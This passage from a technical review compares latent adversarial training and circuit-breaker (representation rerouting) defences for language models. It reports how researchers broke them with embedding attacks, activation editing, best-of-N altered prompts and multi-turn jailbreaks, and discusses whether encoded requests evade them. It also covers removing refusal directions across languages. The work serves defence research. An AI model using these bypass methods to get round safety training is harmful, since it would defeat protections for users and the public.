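Researchers had used LAT on image models since at least 2018. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, March 2024) applied it to failures that developers had not foreseen, including backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) and new classes of attack. Casper and colleagues edited activations only as a way to train models, not to defend against somebody who can edit a deployed model's activations.

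The rationale for latent adversarial training is that a model's layers gradually turn an enormous variety of inputs into more compressed and abstract representations. Many different inputs might therefore lead to the same internal failure, and a search over activations could find that failure directly, even if nobody knows an input that causes it.

The search can also reach activations that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues think this freedom is why LAT can cover more than the known attacks, but some of the training may be on states that never occur. To reduce that risk, they clipped the shifted activations to the range of values in the current batch of examples.

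### The objective and one training step

LAT divides the model at a chosen layer. The first part, $f_{\theta_1}$, turns an input into activations, and the second part, $g_{\theta_2}$, turns those activations into an output. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input, $y_i$ is the output the developer wants, and $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ is all the weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model's output is far from $y_i$. The shift $\delta_i$ is a set of numbers added to the activations, $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures its size (with $p=2$, its ordinary length), and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The inner maximization finds the most damaging shift within the limit, and the outer minimization finds the weights that give the lowest loss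 under it. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds the shift to the input, as $f_{\theta_1}(x_i+\delta_i)$.

One training step goes like this:

1. The developer runs $x_i$ through the model up to the chosen layer and records the activations.
2. A search adjusts the shift over several rounds, each time in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever the shift grows longer than $\epsilon$, the search shortens it to fit. With a limit of 5, a shift of (8, −6), which has length 10, becomes (4, −3).
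3. The developer keeps the final shift in place, runs the remaining layers, and updates the weights to lower the loss.

The next step starts from the updated weights, so the search has to find a new weakness. The search finds only one shift for each example, which may not be the worst, and training never checks the other shifts within the limit.

### Untargeted LAT in March 2024

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random shifts of the same size. For text, their "ordinary" version shifted the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) because a search can adjust embeddings gradually.

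The results were much stronger for images than for text. On a ResNet-50 image classifier tested against 18 kinds of attack absent from its training, LAT improved the trade-off between normal accuracy and accuracy under attack, measured as area under a curve, by 68% more than adversarial training did. Adversarial training left most versions of that classifier less robust to the new attacks than before. On DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model fine-tuned to recognise descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage on misleading examples written by people was only 1.1%.

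For the text-generation experiments, the researchers used Llama-2-7B-chat. They first trained it on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text that also planted eight backdoors, then trained it further on desirable text alone to see whether it would forget the undesirable text and the backdoors. Latent adversarial training (LAT) gave a better trade-off for forgetting harmful text on one dataset, and the methods were about equal on the other. For removing the backdoors, LAT worked best on one dataset and embedding-space training on the other. Every method made a backdoor stronger under some settings.

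None of the experiments involved jailbreaks, and the paper mentions encoded prompts only in a list of known attacks. Casper and colleagues also found that LAT was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose $\epsilon$ or interpret its size. That matters a great deal if LAT is to protect against encoded text, because the change an encoding makes to the activations would have to fall within $\epsilon$.

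### Choosing the shift to produce a harmful answer

An untargeted search only has to spoil the desired output. It could succeed by making a model incoherent, which is of little use for learning to resist a jailbreak. In July 2024 Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific target. Each training example has a harmful request $x_i$, a refusal $c_i$ and a harmful answer $r_i$. Writing $P_\delta(\cdot)$ for the probability the model gives to a reply while the shift is in place, the search minimises

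$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P_\delta(r_i)-\log\bigl(1-P_\delta(c_i)\bigr),$$

and the weight update minimises the same expression with the two replies swapped:

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log P_\delta(c_i)-\log\bigl(1-P_\delta(r_i)\bigr).$$

As an invented example, suppose that without a shift the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05. The attack loss is then 5.30 and the defence loss 0.16. The search finds a shift that changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, which lowers the attack loss to 0.87 and raises the defence loss to 2.12. Training then updates the weights to reduce the defence loss with the shift still applied.

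Another loss, always computed without a shift, preserves the model's ordinary behaviour on harmless conversations. For Llama-2 it rewarded the model for producing the replies in the UltraChat dataset, and for Llama-3 it penalised any departure from the original model's predictions, which preserved ability better.

Sheshadri and colleagues shifted activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the length of the shift at each layer. They chose these limits by trial and shifted activations only at the tokens of the request, not the reply. In contrast, rerouting's training examples for Llama-3 left out the request and kept the harmful answer. Targeted LAT mostly trains the model's response to a distorted request, although the second term of its defence loss also discourages the model from continuing a harmful answer.

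### Six attacks, none of them encoded

The comparison began with refusal training alone. On Llama-2-7B-chat the alternatives were adversarial training against GCG (R2D2) and embedding-space adversarial training. The LAT version added shifts at the four layers to embedding-space training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sheshadri and colleagues report averages over three training runs:

| Test and access needed | Original | Refusal training | With embedding-space training and LAT |
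|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request: text only | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts written by a model (PAIR): text only | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling: control of the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text (AutoPrompt): model weights | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised text (GCG): model weights | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG: model weights | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

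The average attack success rate fell from 19.6% to 6.0% with refusal training and to 1.8% with the full method. Refusal training therefore accounted for most of the drop, though it made PAIR more successful. The Llama-3 comparison has no model with embedding-space training alone, so it doesn't show how much the deeper shifts added.

On Llama-2, R2D2 lowered the average success rate of the six attacks from 15.2% to 2.9%, and embedding-space training alone lowered it to 1.7%. LAT had the lowest average, but it could improve on embedding-space training by at most 1.7 percentage points. Its clearest advantage over R2D2 was that it needed less compute. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while LAT and embedding-space training each needed 9 times as many. R2D2 also used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT.

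The absolute attack success rates depend on the grader. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 8.9% with the StrongREJECT grader used in the table and 54.0% with HarmBench's grader. The methods ranked similarly under both graders.

Llama-3 lost a little general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 0.839 to 0.829 out of 1. It still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. Untargeted LAT reduced general ability less, but it gave much weaker protection against prefilling and GCG, and did about as well or slightly worse against the other attacks.

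No test used Base64, a cipher or look-alike characters. The closest was a Spanish translation, in an experiment on making Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books. The model's score for familiarity with the books, tested in Spanish, fell from 0.683 to 0.038 with the ordinary forgetting method and to 0.012 with LAT added. The ordinary method had already carried over to Spanish almost completely, so little can be concluded about what LAT adds when the same content is written in a different form.

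In the more instructive backdoor experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret string appeared in the prompt, and tried to remove the behaviour without using the string. With the string present, one model's replies scored −12.9 for safety, as rated by a separate model. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, raised the score to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7. LAT worked on all five models. So a shift in activations found by search can stand in for an input change the developer has never seen, which is what a held-out encoding would require. But the request beside the string was in readable English, whereas a cipher changes every word and probably moves the activations much further.

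### When the size limit could cover an encoding

Take a harmful request $x$ and its encoded form $E(x)$. At the trained layer, the encoding moves the activations by a distance

$$d=\|f_{\theta_1}(E(x))-f_{\theta_1}(x)\|_2.$$

If $d$ is at most $\epsilon$, the search could have produced the same activations as the encoded request. The later layers would receive the same input in either case, so a model that refuses under *every* shift within the limit must also refuse the encoded request.

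This argument is stronger than it may first look, because it doesn't require the harmfulness direction to survive the encoding. The search can remove whatever normally leads to refusal, and the model must then learn to refuse using the information that remains. The ciphered political prompts in *How Alignment Routes* looked harmless along a direction fitted on plain text, so a probe along that direction would miss them. A model trained with LAT might still catch them, provided that the cipher had moved the activations only a short way.

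This example reuses the two-dimensional activation (3, 4) for a plain harmful request. The limit is 5, and all the numbers are invented.

| Encoded version | Activation | Distance from (3, 4) | Compared with the limit | Cosine with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encoding | (5, 0) | 4.5 | Inside | 0.60 |
| Second encoding | (−6, 16) | 15 | Three times the limit | 0.54 |

The training objective covers the first encoding but not the second, although the two have similar cosines with the plain request. The model might still refuse the second, since training can generalise beyond the cases it covers. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites work from 2025 in which training against adversarial suffixes of one length protected against much longer ones. That result concerns suffix length, though, and there is no reason to assume that distances between activations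 behave the same way.

Raising the limit to 15 has some theoretical support, but it could also bring harmless requests within the limit. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) finds that, in a simplified attention model, a larger limit on embedding shifts lowers the theoretical upper bound on the model's error under attacks on its input. But if the activations of a harmless request lie at a distance of 8 from those of the harmful request, a limit of 15 means the defence loss can train the model to refuse at the same point where the loss on harmless conversations trains it to answer. If encoded harmful requests lie further from their plain versions than harmless requests do, a single limit of this kind can't cover the encoded requests without also covering the harmless ones.

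The distance $d$ is also hard to define when an encoding changes the number of tokens. The activations at a layer form a table with one row per token, and a shift changes the values without adding rows. Base64 usually adds many tokens, so the tables for the plain and encoded text have different sizes and can't be subtracted. A researcher could compare only the last token's vectors, but later layers also use the other positions, so a small distance there would guarantee nothing. Strictly, the argument covers only encodings that keep the number of tokens the same.

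Casper and colleagues got their best text results by perturbing early layers, such as layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa. At an early layer, before much decoding, the activations for a ciphered request and its plain version probably differ a lot. They may be closer at a later layer, if the model decodes the text at all, but fewer layers then remain to turn the shifted activations into a refusal. Targeted LAT perturbs four layers, which is a reasonable compromise and perhaps a better one for encodings than a single early layer. Neither group measured how far any encoding moves the activations, so this is a guess.

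### Distance compared with learned similarity

Rerouting offers no comparable guarantee, even in principle, because its loss doesn't specify how far protection should extend around a harmful training text. Whether it acts on an encoded request depends on how much the request resembles the adapters' training text in the features they respond to. If the encoded and plain versions share such a feature, rerouting could work on the second encoding in the table despite its distance of 15. It could also fail on the first encoding, because the training doesn't require the adapters to act on nearby points.

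Rerouting can still act once a plain-English answer has begun, whereas targeted LAT depends more on the model refusing at the start. But that refusal would also prevent an answer in cipher, which might not trigger rerouting.

### A later test with disguised requests

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their own data to train three models of seven or eight billion parameters with targeted LAT. They tested the models on attacks that included translation and CodeChameleon. The paper that introduced CodeChameleon describes it as an encryption framework, while Chen and colleagues classify it as a code-based attack. The figures are average StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer, not attack success rates.

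| Model | Translation, before LAT | Translation, after LAT | CodeChameleon, before LAT | CodeChameleon, after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.78 | 6.42 | 23.34 | 19.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.97 | 4.21 | 22.34 | 19.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.48 | 11.26 | 25.87 | 22.81 |

LAT cut the translation scores by 58% to 67% but the CodeChameleon scores by only 12% to 15%. The distance argument would predict this if a translated request stays near the original and an encrypted one does not. The result doesn't confirm the argument, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure the distances, and CodeChameleon mixes encryption with code, so either could explain the smaller drop.

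Chen and colleagues' own variant of LAT trains against many shifts that push the model's later activations in different directions, rather than one shift towards a fixed harmful answer. On the same three models, it reduced the CodeChameleon scores to between 6.33 and 8.88. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater variety of harmful behaviour, including code, covered in training. The result suggests that the direction of a shift matters as well as its distance. An encoding could then defeat ordinary targeted LAT even within the size limit, if it moves the activations in a direction that the search did not cover. Chen and colleagues note that their variant also searches only near the original activations.

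They also found a much larger increase in unwanted refusals than Sheshadri and colleagues had. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, targeted LAT raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 10.0% to 38.4% and Qwen2.5's from 5.6% to 21.5%. Those requests were all in plain text, and nobody tested harmless requests encoded with CodeChameleon, so even the small improvement against CodeChameleon could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

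## How the two defences were broken

Both defences did well in their developers' own tests. Other researchers then attacked them harder, and several reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% or more against representation rerouting (RR). Latent adversarial training (LAT) has had fewer outside tests. The access each attacker had matters as much as the ASR, because someone who sends an encoded request through a chat window controls only the text.

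### The attacks and the access they needed

Three of the attacks required the model's weights. Schwinn and Geisler controlled the input embeddings directly and reached an ASR of 100% on both released RR models in July 2024. Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6% on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral-7B. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, 2024) used the same access to reach 95% on the Llama-3 version and also got past a Llama-3 trained with LAT. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025) edited the activations of a Llama-2-7B trained with LAT while it ran, and the model then refused only 16.9% of harmful requests.

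The other attacks sent the defended model nothing but text:

- Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, obtained harmful answers to 10 of 520 requests from a Llama-2-7B that they had trained with RR themselves, using text prepared against the undefended model.
- Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, reached 52% on the RR version of Llama-3 by sending up to 10,000 altered copies of each request.
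- On Cygnet, which the company Gray Swan offers through an online interface, Hughes and colleagues reached 5% with altered copies alone and 67% when they also set the system prompt to ask for irregularly formatted answers.
- Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, reached 54.2% on the RR version of Llama-3 through conversations of several turns.
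- Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reached 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. They tested twelve defences, but LAT was not among them.

The Cygnet paper also gives 86% in one figure caption. Its introduction, results and appendix all give 67%, so that number has better support.

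These results have three plausible explanations: the search for attacks in the first evaluation was too weak, the attacks produced activations unlike those in training, or the format of the answer changed. More than one can apply to the same attack, and the three have very different implications for encoded text.

### Weak searches in the first evaluation

Schwinn and Geisler assumed the same attacker access as Zou and colleagues and changed only the attack. A better search raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 9.6% to 51.7% with no extra computation. The rate reached 100% when they also generated 20 answers per request during the attack and counted a request as a success if any answer was harmful. The original 9.6% was therefore low more because the search was weak than because the defence was strong. Bailey and colleagues also blame the attack used in the first evaluation, because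 they think its objective was too modest.

This explanation has little bearing on encodings. Schwinn and Geisler expected an attacker with free control of the embeddings to succeed against almost any model, and they also reached 100% ASR on three ordinary models without circuit breakers. An attacker who sends Base64 lacks that control. The RR model's 3.5% ASR on translated requests did not depend on a search, so a better optimiser would not change it.

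The activation-editing result on LAT is similar. The LAT model's refusal rate was 16.9%, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary Llama-2 chat model under the same attack, and the confidence intervals overlap. A model adversarially trained on embeddings refused more often, at 38.1%. Abbas and colleagues found that LAT had concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests, with two directions accounting for about 74% of its variance, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. A concentrated signal is easier to remove once an attacker has located it, although the LAT model resisted somewhat better when the attacker used a direction taken from another model. The experiment used untargeted LAT at a single layer, so the result may not apply to targeted LAT. The attack deliberately removes a direction from every layer, and the study didn't test whether encoding text could weaken the same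 signal as a side effect.

A weak evaluation can also be one that makes too few attempts, and this version of the problem does apply to encodings. Suppose that each altered copy of a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer. Over $N$ independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N = 1-(0.9999)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

A defence could stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts, and an attacker who kept trying could still get harmful answers to most requests. When Hughes and colleagues reused a text that had worked once, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

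On three commercial models, 500 altered copies of a request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 repetitions of the plain request. This suggests that superficial changes to the text contribute to the attack's success beyond the effect of repeated attempts, although the paper doesn't report the comparison for the RR model. A user can try several encodings many times each, so trying each encoding only once would be a lenient test of a defence.

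Nasr and colleagues argue against fixed test sets in general, which they think give a false sense of security because real attackers will try something new. Their 100% result is harder to dismiss than the embedding results because their attack searched over text. But the attacker adapted to the defence and had a large computing budget, so the result doesn't show that a simple encoding would succeed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a later study of another defence on activations, says new defences of this kind must withstand the two embedding attacks. That is a sensible standard for worst-case robustness, but a defence could fail it and still recognise Base64, or pass it on a model that can't read Base64.

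### Activations unlike those in training

RR's adapters may not respond if an attack obtains a harmful answer through activations unlike those in RR's training set. Kumar and colleagues propose this as the reason for their ten successes, but they didn't examine the activations.

Bailey and colleagues trained several detectors on activations from the RR model, then attacked the model without trying to evade them. Many of the detectors failed anyway, often catching none of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the rerouting mechanism, like the detectors, no longer classifies the activations as harmful. They saw a similar pattern in the LAT model.

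The evidence is mixed, though. Detectors that read the answer's tokens still caught the attack, although their scores fell. One detector, which looks for unusual activations at the end of the prompt, worked much better on the RR model than on the original, so RR may have made some of the harm easier to detect.

The experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues is the best evidence for this explanation. They took five conversations in which the RR model had given harmful answers, and kept the final answer word for word while changing what came before it. The answer's activations were closer to those of the harmful texts in the circuit-breaker training data when it followed a direct harmful request, but mostly overlapped with those of the harmless texts when it followed the whole conversation. A small neural network trained to tell the two sets apart was 99.9% accurate on held-out single-turn examples,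 but as more of the conversation was included, it generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful.

This is a serious problem for Zou and colleagues' assumption that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack, because the representation changed with the context even though the output was identical. Bullwinkel and colleagues got nearly the same result when they put the whole conversation into one message, so what mattered was the content of the context rather than its division into turns.

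If the activations on an answer depend on the text before it, an encoded request might shift them too. A circuit breaker might then fail even when a Base64 request is answered in plain English, which had looked like the easy case. This is an extrapolation from conversations in readable English. The evidence is also limited to five conversations and one defended model, and the experiment didn't alter the activations to see whether the breaker would then work.

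More recent work suggests that such answers may not simply look benign inside the model. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three models without either defence and found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as they went on. They read activations at the end of the user's message, while Bullwinkel and colleagues read them on the answer. They also fitted their best-performing direction on whole conversations instead of single requests. Both results could be right if a model represents the harm clearly, but in a form that a defence trained on single requests doesn't detect. Directions fitted on different kinds of attack had only low to moderate cosine similarity. If the same is true of ciphers, a model could decode a request and represent its harm along a direction that the defence wasn't trained to detect.

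LAT may not hold against an attack that goes beyond the activation shifts covered in its training. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack being searched for. LAT runs such a search over activation shifts of limited size, but neither the embedding attack nor an encoding has to stay within that limit. RR runs no such search, and Nasr and colleagues class it with defences trained on existing attacks. That label fits only loosely, since RR trains on harmful text rather than attacks, but its training set is also fixed.

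The attacks most similar to an encoding are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it. The altered copies that broke the RR model more than half the time changed the request's characters but kept it intelligible. Schwinn and Geisler also mention that outside testers were finding the RR models vulnerable to irregularly spaced text, but they give no figures. Neither observation includes activation measurements, so the large number of attempts could account for much of the altered copies' success.

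### A change in the format of the answer

The rise from 5% to 67% on Cygnet is most relevant to encoded *output*, because the requests were irregular in both conditions and the higher rate came after adding an instruction to write the answer irregularly too. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a breaker trained on ordinary answers protects much less well when the answer is spelled differently.

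Several things weaken that reading. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other defences that Gray Swan has not disclosed, and Hughes and colleagues chose the instruction because they thought it might get past a separate filter on the text. They also found that the instruction raised the ASR even though the model didn't always follow it, so some of the rise must come from the instruction itself rather than the format. Testing the same instruction on the open RR model, and comparing responses that followed it with those that didn't, would have separated these possibilities, but they report results with the instruction only for Cygnet.

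In 90% of the Cygnet answers that the automated classifier marked as harmful, the breaker triggered, but only after the model had given some harmful information. These answers included a message that the model had been short-circuited. Hughes and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete, so the 67% includes answers that the breaker cut off.

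The breaker also acted late in Zou and colleagues' small test with a hyphenated word. On an answer written entirely in cipher, it might act even later or not at all. The Cygnet result makes this more plausible, but it involved irregular English, which is much closer to the training data than Base64 is.

### What the defences still prevent

RR's protection varied enormously with the attack. For three of the attacks, there is a comparison with a model that lacked the defence.

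| Attack | ASR without RR | ASR with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared text, 200 attempts per request (Kumar and colleagues) | 95% | 0% |
| Altered copies, up to 10,000 attempts per request (Hughes and colleagues) | 94% | 52% |
| Control of input embeddings (Schwinn and Geisler) | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row compares the same model before and after RR, on the same 100 test requests. The ten successes came when Kumar and colleagues tested all 520 requests. The other rows compare similar models, so the differences are approximate. In the multi-turn test, which is not in the table, the ASR was only slightly lower with RR than without it.

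The quality of the harmful answers also matters. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, still consider circuit breaking effective against a wide range of text attacks. They describe one strong attack that had a high ASR on an RR model, although most of the answers broke down into stuttering and were of little use. This doubt doesn't apply to the embedding attack, because Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the answers scored as harmful and found that the judge had made only one error.

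For a closed model, a low attack success rate on ordinary prompts is useful. Schwinn and Geisler themselves call embedding access an unrealistic threat for closed models, and most people who type a harmful request won't run an optimiser or send the request thousands of times. An operator can also watch for accounts that do. With open weights, the developer can't control embedding access or repeated attempts, so the 100% figures are the relevant ones.

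Common encodings fit neither case well. Converting a request to Base64 requires no access to the model's weights, little skill and only one attempt, so an operator can't assume that attackers won't make the effort. None of the attacks above used Base64 or a letter cipher, so their success rates don't show how well such encodings would work against these defences.

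## Whether harm is represented alike across languages and formats

Comparing human languages partly tests whether a model's activations on harmful text depend on what the text means or on how it is written. Researchers have looked for the same internal directions in several languages, then edited those directions to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Finding a direction and testing it

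The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A researcher records activations on harmful and harmless requests at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

$$r=\bar{x}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Repeating this at every layer and at several tokens gives many candidate directions. The researcher keeps the one whose removal reduces refusals most. With $\hat r=r/\|r\|$, the two edits to an activation $x$ are

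$$x'=x-\hat r(\hat r^\top x)\ \text{(removal)},\qquad x'=x+\alpha r\ \text{(addition)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Both edits require the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the direction at a single layer was enough to cause refusals, but that preventing them required removing it at every layer.

For example, suppose the average activation is (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation (4, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 along $\hat r$. Removing that component leaves (1.6, −1.2), which is orthogonal to $\hat r$. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to the original activation gives (7, 6) and raises the component to 9.

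Editing a model's representations is a stronger test than probing them, because a probe may respond only to a feature such as length. If removing a direction stops the model from refusing, that direction must affect refusal. But it might not represent harm, since the model could judge harm elsewhere and use this direction only to start the refusal.

### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

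Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, applied the method to requests in English and their machine translations into 13 other languages, using models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. They translated the non-English replies back into English, and a classifier judged whether each reply complied with the harmful request.

Removing the English direction made the models comply much more often in every language where they normally refused. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the other languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to 0% in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

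The directions were also nearly parallel across languages, which is good evidence that a model has one refusal mechanism that works across scripts. However, Wang and colleagues' choice of data probably made the languages look more alike. They dropped harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer, so each direction came from requests that already triggered refusal in that language. The data for every language also came from translations of the same prompt collections, so any difference in topic or style between the harmful and harmless sets appeared in every language. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* warns of a related problem, that a direction can appear to transfer to encoded copies of prompts because it picks out individual prompts. The edits are less open to this objection because they changed what the models did.

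### Parallel directions, weaker separation

The models refused less reliably outside English, possibly because harmful and harmless requests lie much closer together in some other languages. This can happen even if the refusal direction is shared. In the invented example, the averages in a second language might be (3.2, 2.6) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Their difference, (1.2, 1.6), is parallel to the English one but has length 2 instead of 5, so harmful requests in that language would push the model less far towards refusal.

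Wang and colleagues measured the separation with silhouette scores. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance from prompts of its own kind and $b$ its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all prompts. A score of 0.5 means that prompts of the other kind are about twice as far away, and a score near 0 means that the two kinds overlap. The table gives these scores beside the share of harmful requests each model complied with before any edit.

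| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: complied | Separation | Qwen2.5-7B: complied | Separation | Gemma-2-9B: complied | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

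All three models separate harmful from harmless requests best in English. Gemma's separation falls least in other languages, and Gemma also complied least often with harmful requests in those languages. The harmful requests that got past refusal lay between the harmful and harmless clusters, as one would expect from weak separation.

But the silhouette scores don't reliably predict compliance in individual languages. On Llama, German has the lowest separation score and a compliance rate of only 3.5%, while Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the highest compliance. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba scores to its harmful prompts forming a compact cluster, even though that cluster is poorly separated from the harmless one. The silhouette score also counts distance in every direction, so prompts could separate well along directions unrelated to refusal.

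The study doesn't establish why separation is weaker outside English. Two likely causes are that safety training relies mostly on English and that pretraining includes less text in other languages. Text in a cipher would be even rarer in both.

### Languages with little training text

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training text. Ivanova (October 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after each direction was removed.

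| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model already complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests, which left little room for any increase. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each edit used:

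$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}.$$

For the English direction on Tajik requests, this measure is (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or about 89%. By this measure, the English direction worked well in all four languages. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English requests, and removing it made the model comply less often with Bashkir requests.

Ivanova concludes that directions from the two languages with the weakest refusals don't reliably change refusal in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian requests from 24.7% to 71.9%, about 63% of the possible increase. The direction still failed on Tajik itself, possibly because a model that rarely refuses in a language provides few good examples from which to estimate a refusal direction.

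Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The refusal mechanism was therefore still available in these languages, although the requests seldom triggered it on their own. If ciphers behave the same way, an encoded request could fail to activate a refusal mechanism that still works.

Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was nearly orthogonal to it (cosine about −0.01). Similarity to English peaked at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. A defence at one fixed layer could miss both signals.

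These results come from one model and machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir, so some of the differences could reflect poor translation. A correctly applied cipher avoids this problem because it can be reversed exactly.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The cross-language studies measured activations at the few fixed tokens that chat models add after a request to mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, activations at these tokens mostly encode the decision to refuse, while activations at the last token of the request mostly encode harmfulness.

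The models refused fewer harmful requests when the fixed tokens were missing. The refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3, with smaller drops on the other two models. To see what each position represented, the paper examined harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for these mistakes still grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the final fixed token they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

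Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the final fixed token. On Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the highest refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

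Both edits could cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which harm and refusal would lead to different words. In their reply-inversion experiment, they followed the request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model was supposed to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin.

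Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from a harmful request changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The main results are for Qwen2, and Zhao and colleagues report similar results on the other models.

This is stronger evidence than the clusters, because one edit changed the model's stated judgement of harm and the other mostly did not. It also limits what can be concluded from the language experiments. Wang and colleagues showed that languages share a refusal direction, and they describe refusal as downstream of recognising harm. They did not show that the same request in German and English has the same representation of harm at its last tokens.

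### Registering harm without refusing

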